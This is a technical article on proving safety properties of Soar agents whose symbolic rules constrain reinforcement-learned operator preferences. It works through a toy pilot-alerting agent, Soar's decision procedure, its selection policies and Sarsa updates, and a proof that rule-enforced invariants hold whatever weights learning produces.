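# Formal guarantees for agents that combine symbolic decision rules with reinforcement-learned preferences

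## Agents that choose by rules and by learned numbers

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Some agents choose in two stages. First, rules written by a programmer determine which actions are available. Then the agent picks one of them using numbers it has adjusted from experience. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Such a proof normally applies to a system that does not change afterward, but a two-stage agent may keep adjusting its numbers for as long as it runs. This raises the question of which proofs still hold after the numbers change.

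Soar is a long-standing example of the two-stage design. It is a cognitive architecture, which Laird (2022) describes in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* as the fixed, task-independent machinery an agent uses to learn, store and apply its knowledge. Researchers first built Soar around symbolic rules in the early 1980s and later added reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from rewards.

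The case for combining rules with learned numbers is that some knowledge is available before an agent runs and some only afterwards. A programmer knows in advance that a robot should not drive into walls, and can quickly write a rule to that effect. The same programmer may not know which approach speed works best at each distance from an object, or whether a particular pilot wants to hear about a moderate sensor fault. The agent has to learn the best speeds from experience and the pilot's preference from the pilot. In Soar, as Laird describes it, the learned numbers influence a choice only where the agent's other knowledge is insufficient to make it. Laird expects the agent to learn faster and with less risk of dangerous behaviour, since it doesn't have to hit walls to learn to avoid them.

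None of this makes the combined agent easy to predict. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, a work on verifying agents that adapt, warns that the interactions between rules make rule sets very hard to verify even before any learning starts. She also passes on a remark from members of the Soar project that a simple learning mechanism can substantially reduce the predictability of a Soar system. (They had in mind chunking, which adds new rules, and not the adjustment of numbers.)

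### Rules, operators and rewards

A Soar agent represents its current situation in a working memory, which holds sensor data, goals and intermediate conclusions. A production rule is an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match the contents of that memory. All matching rules fire in parallel, and the agent decides only between operators, selecting one at a time. An operator is an action or an inference step, such as "move forward" or "add these two numbers".

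Rules influence the selection by creating preferences. The Soar manual lists several symbolic preferences, with which a rule can mark an operator as acceptable (a candidate for selection), required, prohibited, or better or worse than another. A prohibited operator cannot be selected, whatever its other preferences. A numeric preference instead attaches a number to an operator. Soar's fixed decision procedure uses these numbers only when more than one operator remains after it has applied the symbolic preferences. These remaining operators form the candidate set.

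The agent learns its numbers through reinforcement learning. It acts, receives a reward (a number that is high when things went well), and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a central tension in this method. The agent must explore, trying actions of unknown worth to learn about them, but it must at some point exploit, favouring the actions it already believes to be good. An agent that explores will therefore sometimes pick an operator that is inferior according to its learned numbers.

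What the agent learns is a Q-value for each pairing of a state with an operator: an estimate of the future reward that follows from taking the operator in that state. The estimate discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. In Soar each learnable numeric preference has a current value, its weight, and an operator's Q-value is the sum of the weights that apply to it. Soar's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the manual, gives the following update for a rule of learning with the name Sarsa:

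change in Q(now) = α × [ r + γ × Q(next) − Q(now) ]

Here r is the reward, Q(now) is the Q-value of the operator just taken, and Q(next) is that of the operator the agent selects next. The learning rate α (0.3 by default in Soar) sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ (0.9 by default) is the discount factor. The bracketed term is positive when the reward plus the discounted Q(next) exceeds Q(now), which is what the agent had expected, and the estimate then rises.

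### A small alerting agent

The running example is a toy agent that warns a pilot about a faulty sensor. It simplifies a Soar co-pilot agent that Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues built and tried out in a flight simulator, described in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025). The published agent monitors three position sensors and can switch between them, while the toy version monitors one and has two operators, *warn* and *stay silent*.

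At every decision, the sensor's error lies in one of four ranges: normal, level 1, level 2 or safety-critical. One rule proposes both operators as acceptable in every range. A second rule prohibits warning in the normal range, and a third prohibits silence in the safety-critical range. At levels 1 and 2, the rules prohibit neither operator.

| Sensor error | Candidate set | What settles the choice |
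|---|---|---|
| Normal | stay silent | rule against warning |
| Level 1 | warn, stay silent | learned weights |
| Level 2 | warn, stay silent | learned weights |
| Safety-critical | warn | rule against silence |

The agent has four weights, one for each operator at each of the two middle levels, so every Q-value is a single weight. Its reward at those levels is +1 if it does what the pilot wants and −1 if it does not. Ganeriwala and colleagues used the same rewards in their training trials, in which a script simulated a pilot who wanted warnings at level 2 and above.

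Suppose all four weights start at 0 and the error stays at level 2 for a while. The agent warns, the pilot approves, and the agent warns again. The first update is 0.3 × [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.3, which raises the weight for warning at level 2 from 0 to 0.3. If the pilot also approves the second warning and a third follows, the next update is 0.3 × [1 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.3] = 0.291, which raises the weight to 0.591. The weight for silence at level 2 is still 0, because the agent has not tried silence. With a pilot who dislikes warnings, the first update would have lowered the weight for warning to −0.3. Two copies of this agent, with identical rules, can therefore behave quite differently at the middle levels after a few flights with different pilots.

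### Models and model checking

Proving anything about such an agent requires a mathematical model of it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical choice, a transition system. Such a system consists of a set of states, some of them initial, a set of actions, and a list of possible moves, each leading from one state to another by one action. Each state is labelled with simple statements that are true in it, such as "the error is at level 2". A run is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the listed moves, possibly forever. The model is called nondeterministic if it lists several moves from the same state without specifying which one happens.

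A Markov chain gives the probability of each possible next state for every state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. A Markov decision process gives a separate set of probabilities for each action in each state, but does not specify which action the agent will take. A policy specifies, for every state, which action the agent takes or the probability that it takes each one. Combining a Markov decision process with such a policy yields a Markov chain.

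Suppose, with invented figures, that an error at level 2 becomes safety-critical at the next reading with probability 0.1 if the agent has warned and 0.3 if it has stayed silent. The probability is lower after a warning because the pilot may have acted on it. If the agent warns at level 2 nine times out of ten, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12. If it warns half the time, the probability is 0.20. The decision process is the same, but the different policies produce different chains.

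Model checking automatically checks whether a model satisfies a property. Gordon describes it as essentially a brute-force search through all the states the system can reach. If the property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a run that violates the property. If the search finishes without finding a violation, it proves that the model contains none, which testing cannot do. The proof does not cover respects in which the model misrepresents the real system. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents in the model, so much research has gone into shrinking the search. Gordon cites a system with 10^120 states that such reductions had made feasible to check. For Markov chains and decision processes, probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM compute how likely an event is as well as whether it can happen.

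### Three kinds of property, and four to test

A safety property states that something bad never happens. The simplest kind is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, an office robot must never enter the conference room while a meeting is on. Any violation of a safety property occurs at a definite point in a run, so the steps up to that point are enough to prove it.

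A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that the same robot visits the break room at some point. No finite stretch of behaviour can refute this, because the visit might still come. A counterexample is therefore an endless run, typically a loop in which the system never does what it should. In probabilistic models, "eventually" often means "with probability 1" rather than "on every conceivable run". For example, a coin tossed for ever could in principle land tails every time, but the probability of this is 0.

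A quantitative property sets a lower or upper bound on the probability of an event. Checking whether it holds requires a model that includes probabilities.

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, writes □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". With → for "implies" and ¬ for "not", the four properties of the alerting agent are these:

1. It always warns in the safety-critical range: □(safety-critical → warn).
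2. It never warns in the normal range: □(normal → ¬warn).
3. Whenever the error is at level 2, it warns with probability at least 0.95.
4. If level 2 persists, it eventually warns: □(□ level 2 → ◇ warn).

The first two properties are invariants, the third is quantitative and the fourth is a liveness property. The threshold of 0.95 is arbitrary, but a certifying authority might well ask for a similar figure. Property 4 is much less demanding than property 3 because it has no deadline. An agent that stayed silent through a thousand readings at level 2 and then warned would satisfy it.

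### What it means to survive learning

Let W be the set of all weight settings that learning can produce, given the starting weights and every sequence of situations and rewards that the agent could meet. A property survives learning if it meets two conditions:

- for every setting in W, the agent has the property when its weights stay frozen at that setting;
- the agent also has the property while it is learning, when the weights may change between one decision and the next.

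The second condition is needed because a property that holds when the weights are frozen can fail when learning changes them. For example, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with an exit at each end. It always walks left under one weight setting and always walks right under another, so it eventually leaves if either setting is frozen. If learning switches the setting after every step, the robot paces back and forth for ever. For a quantitative property, the second condition applies to the weights in force at each decision, so property 3 requires a probability of at least 0.95 at every reading at level 2, including the early ones.

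We can roughly bound W for the alerting agent. Rewards lie between −1 and +1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the discounted sum of future rewards is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in absolute value. If every Q-value lies between −10 and 10, the update target r + γ × Q(next) also lies in that range, since it is at least −1 − 9 and at most 1 + 9. Each update moves the old value only part of the way towards the target, so weights that start at 0 stay between −10 and 10 however long the agent learns. Some combinations of weights within these limits may be unreachable, but a proof that covers every combination within the limits also covers W.

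This requirement is stricter than those in much related work. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) take a Markov decision process, a policy that has finished training and a probabilistic formula, and use a model checker to decide whether the formula holds. The result applies only to that policy, and further training would produce a different one. Goodall and colleagues say that safe learning aims for a guarantee at deployment, and that one may also want the guarantee during exploration. The second condition above requires it during exploration.

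Gordon's own work is the closest precedent. Her agents follow plans in the form of finite-state automata, which are small transition systems, and learn by editing the plan, for instance by deleting an action. She proves in advance that certain kinds of edit are safe for whole classes of properties, meaning that any such property that held before the edit still holds afterwards and need not be rechecked. Her result covers changes to a plan's structure, whereas the definition here concerns changes to weights under fixed rules, but in both cases the designer needs only one proof. After other edits, her agents must verify the plan again, and she offers algorithms that recheck only the affected part. One of these ran up to half a billion times faster than verifying from scratch. More recently, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes running the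 verifier alongside the learner and letting it steer exploration whenever the margin by which a property holds becomes too small.

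## How rules and numbers produce one decision

A proof that covers every weight setting has to account for every choice the weights can influence. In Soar, the weights can influence only the last step of the decision procedure. Given the same working memory, the earlier steps run the same way whatever the weights are.

The Soar manual divides the decision cycle into five phases: input, proposal, decision, application and output. During input, new sensor data enter working memory. During proposal, production rules fire in waves, because one rule's result can make another rule match. For example, a rule that classifies the sensor error may trigger one that proposes *warn*, which may trigger another that compares *warn* with *stay silent*. Soar runs the decision procedure once no more rules start or stop matching. During application, rules written for the selected operator carry it out, and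 during output, Soar sends any resulting commands to the outside world.

A preference lasts only as long as the rule that created it still matches. In Laird's example, a robot has a rule that proposes moving forward when nothing blocks its path. When an object comes within range, the rule stops matching and Soar withdraws the proposal. The alerting agent's prohibition on silence likewise lasts only while the error is in the safety-critical range.

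Rule conditions cannot test the weights, because Soar keeps preferences in a separate memory that rules have no access to. Only acceptable preferences also appear in working memory, so a rule can respond to *warn* being a candidate, but not to its weight of 0.591. The weights affect later rule firings only through the operator the agent selects and its consequences.

### From the proposals to a candidate set

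The decision procedure has eight steps, which the manual gives in this order:

1. **Require.** If exactly one operator has a require preference and no rule prohibits it, Soar selects it and skips the remaining steps.
2. **Acceptable.** Otherwise, Soar collects every operator that has an acceptable preference.
3. **Prohibit.** It removes the prohibited operators.
4. **Reject.** It removes the operators that have a reject preference.
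5. **Better and worse.** It removes every operator that is worse than another one on the list.
6. **Best.** If any remaining operator has a best preference, it removes those that have none.
7. **Worst.** It removes operators with a worst preference, unless all of them have one.
8. **Indifferent.** It tests whether the agent may choose freely among the operators that are left.

If a single operator remains after step 4, 5, 6 or 7, Soar selects it immediately without using the weights. This forces the alerting agent to warn in the safety-critical range, where step 3 removes *stay silent*.

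The order of the steps has consequences that a programmer could easily miss. Reject and prohibit both remove an operator, but the require test comes before both and checks only for prohibitions. If one rule requires an operator and another rejects it, Soar selects it, but if the second rule prohibits it, the decision procedure stops with an impasse. A rule meant to always exclude an action should therefore prohibit it. Similarly, an operator that is better than a "best" operator beats it, because step 5 comes before step 6. The manual acknowledges that this is counterintuitive but says a direct comparison of two operators should outweigh a statement about only one.

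Contradictory rules can also go unnoticed. Suppose one rule makes A better than B, another makes B better than A, and a third candidate, C, appears in neither rule. Step 5 removes both A and B, since each is worse than another candidate, and Soar selects C without reporting a conflict. The source code of Soar's 2012 kernel, version 9.3.2, produces the same result and reports a conflict only if the contradictions leave no candidate.

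Soar's *decide select* command bypasses the whole procedure. According to the *decide* page of the command reference, it forces the agent to take a given operator at the next decision regardless of preferences. The operator must have been proposed, but the 2012 kernel applies the forced selection before even the require test, so a prohibition does not block it. A claim that the alerting agent never stays silent in the safety-critical range therefore assumes that nobody issues this command while the agent is running.

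### When a number turns an impasse into a choice

If several operators reach step 8, Soar checks each of them. An operator passes if it has a numeric preference or a plain indifferent preference, which marks it as no better or worse than the alternatives. It also passes if rules have declared it indifferent to every other remaining operator, pair by pair. If rules declare A indifferent to B and B indifferent to C, Soar does not infer that A is indifferent to C. Soar chooses among the operators only if they all pass. Otherwise, it declares a tie impasse.

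Adding a numeric preference can turn an impasse into a choice, but only if every other candidate also passes the test. Suppose the programmer gives the alerting agent a third operator, *flash a light*, acceptable at level 2, and forgets to attach a number to it. *Warn* and *stay silent* still have their weights, but the new operator fails the test, so the agent can no longer choose any of the three directly. Attaching 0 to *flash a light* restores the choice, as would −10 or +10, because the test checks only whether a numeric preference is present.

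Learning that only adjusts existing numbers therefore can't create a tie or remove one. The tie depends on which rules match. For the same reason learning can't bring back an operator that an earlier step removed. Numeric preferences have no effect on the other impasses either:

| Impasse | Cause | Would numeric preferences remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several operators remain and at least one fails the indifference test | Yes, if they make every operator pass |
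| Conflict | Better and worse preferences eliminate every operator | No |
| Constraint failure | Rules require two operators, or require and prohibit the same one | No |
| State no-change | Rules propose no operator, or prohibit or reject all of them | No |
| Operator no-change | The agent has selected an operator but lacks the rules to apply it, or the action takes several cycles | No, the choice has already happened |

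A state no-change impasse would be the dangerous one for the alerting agent. Suppose someone adds a mute button, with a rule that prohibits warning while it is on. If the error becomes safety-critical while the button is on, the rules prohibit both operators and the agent selects neither. A learned preference for warning cannot help, however strong, because the weights of prohibited operators never enter the calculation.

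When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a substate, a separate context in which the agent selects and applies further operators. After a tie, for example, the agent might simulate each option and compare the results. The impasse ends when this work produces, for example, a preference that breaks the tie. Soar may also learn a new rule from the work through chunking. If all the tied operators have numbers attached, the agent chooses immediately, without this deliberation. Whether that is an improvement depends on the task. The agent may have no way to work out what a pilot likes, but it may well be able to work out that a route is blocked.

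### Turning weights into probabilities

For an agent with n learnable rules, the manual writes out the sum that makes up an operator's Q-value as

Q(s, o) = w₁φ₁(s, o) + w₂φ₂(s, o) + … + wₙφₙ(s, o)

where wᵢ is the weight in rule i, and φᵢ(s, o) is 1 if that rule matches operator o in state s and 0 if it does not. Hand-written numbers that the agent never adjusts simply add to the sum. Soar can also average the numbers, but its learning mechanism works correctly only with sums.

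Soar recognises a learnable rule by its form. Its conditions must test for a proposed operator, and its only action must be to attach one constant number to that operator. If a rule also marks the operator as best, the agent will never adjust the rule's number. This restriction makes verification easier because no learnable rule can also contain a symbolic preference.

The simplest arrangement has one rule for every state-operator pair, as in the alerting agent. For larger tasks, programmers use rules that each cover many states. Nason and Laird's *Soar-RL* (2004), which introduced reinforcement learning into Soar, gives the example of an agent in a maze considering a move east. One rule assigns the move −0.82 for a particular location and destination. Another assigns it −5 whenever there is a monster to the east. When both rules apply, the move's Q-value is their sum, −5.82. The monster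 rule applies everywhere in the maze, so what the agent learns from a monster in one corner changes how it responds to monsters in corners it has never visited.

A selection policy converts the Q-values of the candidate set into a choice. Under the Boltzmann policy, which Nason and Laird used, the probability of operator i is

P(i) = exp(Qᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all candidates. The temperature T is a positive number that controls how strongly the agent favours high Q-values. At a very high temperature the choice is nearly uniform, and at a very low one the agent almost always takes the operator with the highest value.

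The epsilon-greedy policy uses only the ranking. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes an operator with the highest Q-value, and with probability ε it picks at random from the whole candidate set, including the top operator. If there are n candidates and m of them share the highest value, then

P(i) = ε/n + (1 − ε)/m for an operator with the highest value, and ε/n for any other.

Soar defaults to a third policy, which it calls softmax, although elsewhere that word often means the Boltzmann formula. Soar's version chooses candidates with probability proportional to their Q-values, which creates a problem when some values are zero or negative. According to the command reference, the policy chooses uniformly at random if it encounters a non-positive value. But in the 2012 kernel code reproduced in Soar's *exploration.h File Reference*, it does this only if no candidate has a positive value.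 Otherwise, candidates at or below zero are never chosen.

The difference matters for the alerting agent. After the two approved warnings in the earlier example, its Q-values at level 2 are 0.591 for *warn* and 0 for *stay silent*. The same weights then give very different behaviour:

| Policy | Probability of warning |
|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 (Soar's default value) | 0.95 |
| Boltzmann, T = 25 (Soar's default value) | 0.506 |
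| Boltzmann, T = 0.1 | 0.997 |
| Softmax, as in the 2012 code | 1 |
| Softmax, as in the command reference | 0.5 |

At the default temperature, the Boltzmann policy gives the learned Q-values little influence over the agent's choice. Even if the Q-values were at opposite ends of their possible range, 10 for warning and −10 for silence, the agent would warn with a probability of only about 0.69, so no weights that learning can produce would reach the 0.95 that property 3 requires. With an epsilon-greedy policy, the probability only just reaches 0.95 whenever warning has the higher Q-value, however small the difference.

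The Boltzmann policy gives every candidate some chance, and so does epsilon-greedy if ε is above zero. Softmax as coded in 2012 does not, so the alerting agent would never try silence at level 2 again unless the weight for warning fell to zero or below. The manual advises switching to one of the other two policies when learning is on. The programmer has to do this manually, because Soar has not made the switch automatically since version 9.3.2. Soar can also reduce ε or T step by step as the agent runs. This option is off by default, but when it is on, the probabilities change over time even if the weights are frozen.

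Soar rechecks the preferences while it applies an operator, and drops the operator if the preferences no longer support it. This recheck does not repeat the random draw. In the 2012 kernel, it returns the whole candidate set, so a change in the numbers alone does not make Soar drop an operator it has started to apply.

### Updating the weights

The Sarsa update uses Q(next), the Q-value of the operator that the agent actually selects next. The alternative, Q-learning, uses the highest Q-value available at the next decision, whether or not the agent takes that operator:

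change in Q(now) = α × [ r + γ × max Q(next) − Q(now) ]

Sarsa estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its exploratory choices, while Q-learning estimates the value of taking the best-rated operator at every later step. According to Soar's *rl* command page, reinforcement learning is off by default and uses Sarsa when turned on.

The manual works through an update in which two rules contribute to the same operator. One attaches 2.3 to it and the other −1, so Q(now) is 1.3. The agent selects the operator and receives a reward of 1. The next operator it selects has a Q-value of 0.5. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the change is

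0.3 × [1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3] = 0.045.

Soar divides the calculated change of 0.045 equally between the two contributing rules, adding 0.0225 to each. Their weights become 2.3225 and −0.9775, and the operator's Q-value rises to 1.345. Without the division, the Q-value would change by the calculated amount multiplied by the number of contributing rules.

Suppose the next decision had also included a candidate with a Q-value of 2, which the agent passed over while exploring. Sarsa would give the same result as before. Q-learning would use the maximum Q-value, 2, so the change would be 0.3 × [1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.3] = 0.45 and the new weights would be 2.525 and −0.775. The manual's formula takes this maximum over all the learnable operators proposed at the next decision. The 2012 code takes it over only the candidates that remain after the symbolic steps, so the weight of a prohibited operator cannot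 inflate the estimate.

Equal division gives each rule the same share of credit or blame, regardless of how much it contributed to the outcome. In the maze example, a total change of −1 lowers the location rule's value from −0.82 to −1.32 and the monster rule's from −5 to −5.5, even if the monster alone caused the bad result. Repeated experience in different places can correct these errors, because the rules will apply in different combinations.

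Sarsa can't calculate an update until the agent has selected its next operator, so the agent makes that selection with the old weights. If a pilot objects to a warning at level 2 and the error is still at level 2 at the next decision, the objection can affect only the decisions after that one.

Weights can also change after a choice they did not affect. Nason and Laird store the contributing numeric rules for every selected operator, even when symbolic preferences alone determined the selection, and the 2012 kernel also updates weights when only one candidate remains. This does not affect the alerting agent, which has weights only at the two middle levels. It would if the programmer added a rule with a single weight, starting at 0, for warning at any level. An approved warning in the safety-critical range, followed by another forced warning, would raise this weight by 0.3. The Q-value for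 warning at level 2 would then rise too, so the prohibition on silence would affect the agent's choices in a range where it does not apply.

Symbolic preferences can speed up learning considerably. Nason and Laird tested this on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a boat must ferry both groups across a river without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The agent received +1 for success, −1 for failure and nothing for other moves. Using only learned numbers, it generally succeeded by the end of 500 runs, and Nason and Laird attribute its remaining mistakes to the randomness of the selection policy. They then added one rule that gave a worst preference to any move that undid the previous one. The run lengths then fit on a plot with a scale of 45 moves, compared with 250 in the first experiment.

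In the other test, a game called Eaters, an agent learned preferences that a programmer could have written by hand. The agent moves around a board and earns 10 points for bonus food, 5 for normal food and none for an empty cell. After 20 training runs of 600 moves each, an agent with three learnable rules had weights of 50.12, 29.38 and 5.66 for the three kinds of move. It performed identically to a non-learning agent whose symbolic preferences ranked the moves in the same order. Adding 56 rules about what the following move could reach improved performance slightly but consistently. Because Q-values are sums, the agent could learn these rules separately from the first three, whereas a table of every combination would have needed 168 entries.

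### Rewards across gaps and substates

Soar collects rewards from a structure in working memory called the reward link. At the start of every decision phase, it adds up all the numbers there. For example, rewards of 1.0 and −0.2 count as 0.8. Production rules have to copy outside feedback to this link, so the programmer determines what the agent counts as a reward.

Soar keeps no record of which rewards it has already counted. If the rules leave a pilot's approval on the link for three decisions, the agent receives +1 three times for one approval. If several approvals are on the link at once, the reward for a single decision can exceed 1, which would invalidate the earlier bound of 10 on the alerting agent's weights.

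Some operators have no learnable numbers, and the agent may select several of these in a row. The manual calls such a stretch a gap. By default, Soar carries the update across it. For a gap of n decisions,

change in Q(now) = α × [ r₁ + γ × r₂ + … + γ^n × rₙ₊₁ + γ^(n+1) × Q(next) − Q(now) ]

where r₁ to rₙ₊₁ are the successive rewards and Q(next) belongs to the first operator with learnable numbers after the gap. The alerting agent has a gap whenever the error leaves the middle levels. Suppose it warns at level 2 with a Q-value of 0.591 and the pilot approves. The error is safety-critical at the next decision, where the agent receives no reward, and then returns to level 2, where the agent warns again. The change is 0.3 × [1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.591 − 0.591], or about 0.266. If the programmer disables propagation across gaps, Soar treats Q(next) as 0 and the change is only about 0.123.

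In a substate, Soar learns separately. Each substate has its own reward link, and rewards there affect only the operators selected there. An interaction arises when an operator in the main state takes several decisions to carry out and the agent works through the details in a substate. If the main state receives three rewards during that time, the update for the long-running operator is

change in Q(now) = α × [ r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + γ³ × Q(next) − Q(now) ].

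The *hrl-discount* setting controls this discounting. When it is off, Soar adds the three rewards at full value and discounts Q(next) only once. Three rewards of 1 then count as 3 instead of 2.71, and the bracket's target can reach 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, again outside the earlier bound. The Soar manual's chapter on learning lists the default as "on", but the command page lists it as "off", so anyone modelling such an agent should set it explicitly. After other impasses, the update proceeds as if the interruption had not happened.

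A substate can also vanish right after the agent selects an operator in it, so there is no next operator to supply Q(next). Soar therefore stores each weight as two numbers, one estimating the immediate reward and the other the discounted value of what follows. When the substate vanishes, Soar updates only the immediate reward estimate. Setting Q(next) to zero would teach the agent that nothing good could follow, even though the task may only have been suspended.

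### Other divisions between hand-written and learned

ACT-R is a cognitive architecture that puts more emphasis than Soar on modelling human thought. It fires one production rule at a time, choosing among the matching rules according to their utilities, with probabilities similar to those of a Boltzmann distribution. In the version that Nason and Laird compare with Soar, a rule's utility is P × G − C. The programmer writes the rules and sets G, the value of the goal. The agent learns P, the probability of reaching the goal after firing the rule, and C, the expected cost. If the goal is worth 20, a rule with a 90% chance of success and a cost of 5 has a utility of 13. Later versions learn utilities directly from rewards.

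ACT-R has no counterpart to Soar's symbolic preferences between options. Nason and Laird point out that a programmer cannot directly state that one rule is better than another. The rules' conditions have to exclude anything that must never happen, because a low utility only makes a rule less likely to fire.

Belief-desire-intention agents use a library of hand-written plans. Each plan names the goal or event it responds to and a context condition that must hold before the agent may use it. Several plans may be applicable at once, and a conventional agent picks one by a fixed rule, such as their order in the library. Agents that learn plan selection record which plans succeeded in which situations and favour those with a good record, but the plans and their context conditions stay fixed. A plan's record can be hard to judge because plans call other plans, and a sound plan may fail because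 the agent chose poorly among the plans it calls.

A partial program is ordinary code that explicitly leaves some decisions to be learned. In Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines, the programmer writes a controller as finite-state machines that can call one another. Some machine states are choice points, with several permitted continuations. The agent learns a Q-value for each continuation, given the state of the environment and the position in the program. It discounts and sums the rewards it collects between choice points, much as Soar does across a gap. ALisp, by David Andre and Russell, applies the same idea to Lisp programs, with their subroutines, parameters and variables.

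The alerting agent would be a very short partial program that warns if the error is safety-critical, stays silent if it is normal, and otherwise lets the learner choose between the two. The program lists all the learner's options at that choice point in one place. In Soar, by contrast, any number of separate rules can propose, prohibit or rank operators in the same state, so a programmer can add knowledge without rewriting existing rules. But because no single rule specifies the whole candidate set, finding it requires working out which rules match together in every state the agent can reach.

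## Properties that hold whatever the weights are

The weights affect only which member of the candidate set the agent selects. If a property holds whichever member it selects, the property holds for every weight setting, and the proof remains valid when learning changes the weights. To show this, we compare the agent with a simpler model that has no weights.

C(s) denotes the candidate set in state s. The nondeterministic model has the same states and rules as the agent, but where the agent uses its weights to choose an operator from C(s), the model allows any of them. It therefore includes a move from s to s′ whenever some operator in C(s) could cause it. The agent takes one of these operators at each decision, so the model includes every move the agent makes.

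### Every run of the agent is a run of the model

At any moment, the learning agent has a state s and a collection w, which contains the weights and anything else the learner stores, such as the last reward or the current temperature. The claim is that if we leave w out of any run of the agent, the remaining sequence of states is a run of the model.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The agent and the model have the same initial states, so the claim holds before the first step. Suppose it holds for the first n steps, and the agent is in state s with learned values w. The agent selects an operator o, which belongs to C(s) whatever w is, and the environment moves to a state s′ that can follow o. The model includes this move, so the claim also holds for n + 1 steps. Learning may change w in the meantime, but the next step of the argument works for any w. An endless run of the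 agent is also a run of the model, since the model includes every move in it.

Any property that holds on all runs of the model therefore holds on all runs of the agent. This covers both parts of the definition of surviving learning, because frozen weights are the case where w never changes.

The proof does not depend on rewards, the learning rate or the update formula, so it holds for Sarsa, Q-learning and even a learner with a bug in its arithmetic. If Soar counts one approval three times because a rule left it on the reward link, the weights will be wrong, but the proof still holds. It does not hold under Soar's *decide select* command, which can force an operator outside C(s).

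In *Principles of Model Checking*, Baier and Katoen (2008) define a trace as the sequence of labels along a run, and a linear-time property as a set of permitted traces. They prove the standard theorem that if every trace of the agent is also a trace of the model, then every linear-time property that holds for the model also holds for the agent. They also prove the converse. If the agent had a trace that the model lacks, the property that permits exactly the model's traces would hold for the model and fail for the agent.

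Baier and Katoen give the example of two processes that must never use a shared resource at the same time. In the original design, either process may go first when both are waiting. Deleting the move that lets the second process go first gives the first one priority. Mutual exclusion still holds without a new proof, because deleting a move cannot add a trace. A learned preference works like this priority rule, except that learning may rule out different moves at different times.

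For the alerting agent, let each state of the model record the current error range and the operator the agent selects for it. The rules leave six of the eight possible pairs:

- normal, silent
- level 1, warn
- level 1, silent
- level 2, warn
- level 2, silent
- safety-critical, warn

If the error can jump from any range to any other, any of these six states can follow any of the six, including itself, which makes 36 moves. Property 1, that the agent always warns in the safety-critical range, could fail only in the state "safety-critical, silent". Property 2, that it never warns in the normal range, could fail only in the state "normal, warn". The model contains neither state, so both properties hold on every run, for every pilot and every history of rewards.

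Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, prove a similar result for learners that control physical systems. Their model consists of a program that permits several control actions in each situation, and differential equations for the physics. From the program they derive a controller monitor, a formula that is true if the program permits a given action in a given state. The learner chooses only among actions that pass this check. Their definition of a learning process includes the learner's internal data, such as a table of Q-values or a neural network, and allows that data to change in any way. They prove that every state the learner reaches is safe as long as the equations describe the real physics correctly.

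### Four ways to break the argument

The argument needs four conditions, and small changes to the alerting agent can violate each of them. (It also takes the set of rules as fixed, so it does not cover an agent that adds rules through chunking.)

The candidate set must not depend on the weights. Suppose a programmer gives silence a single learnable weight that applies in every range, and modifies the decision procedure to ignore a prohibition on any operator whose Q-value exceeds 5. With the settings used so far, n approved silences in a row raise a weight from 0 to 10 × (1 − 0.97ⁿ), which is 4.88 after 22 updates and 5.04 after 23. Silence then returns to the candidate set in the safety-critical range, and the agent may fail to warn. A model built from the initial weights would not reveal this failure, nor would any test with fewer than 23 approvals. Weights can, however, safely narrow the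 choice within the candidate set. The 2012 softmax code, for example, sometimes excludes some candidates but always selects from C(s).

A rule may test a weight, or anything computed from one, only if the model treats the tested value as free to change at any time. Soar's rules cannot read weights directly, but other software could pass the information back. Suppose a program outside Soar reads the weight for warning at level 2 and switches on an input called "dislikes warnings" when the weight falls below −5. A new rule prohibits warning while this input is on. If the error becomes safety-critical while the input is on, the agent has no candidates, as with the mute button. Checking a model that keeps the input off, its initial value, wrongly confirms property 1. The problem shows up when the model allows the input to be on or off at any reading. The programmer can then restrict the new rule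 to levels 1 and 2, and the proof works for any value of the input. Rules may also test which operator the agent selected last, even though this depends on the weights, because the model already allows every possible selection.

The model's state must include everything the rules test, or the model must allow every outcome that the omitted details could produce. Suppose a rule prohibits further warnings once the pilot has acknowledged one. A model that records only the error range gives *warn* as the only candidate in the safety-critical range. But the real agent may have already warned at level 2 and received an acknowledgement, which would leave it with no candidates when the error becomes safety-critical. A model that omits acknowledgements must therefore also allow an empty candidate set in that range.

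Finally, the model of the environment must allow everything the real environment does. Properties 1 and 2 depend little on this, because the rules determine the choice from the current range alone, but other properties depend on it more. Suppose a rule prohibits silence at level 2, and the designer wants to prove that the pilot always gets a warning before the error becomes safety-critical. The proof succeeds if, in the model, the error starts in the normal range and can move only to a neighbouring range, because it must then pass through level 2. But a real sensor may fail abruptly, so that the error jumps straight from normal to safety-critical, and the proof does not cover that case.

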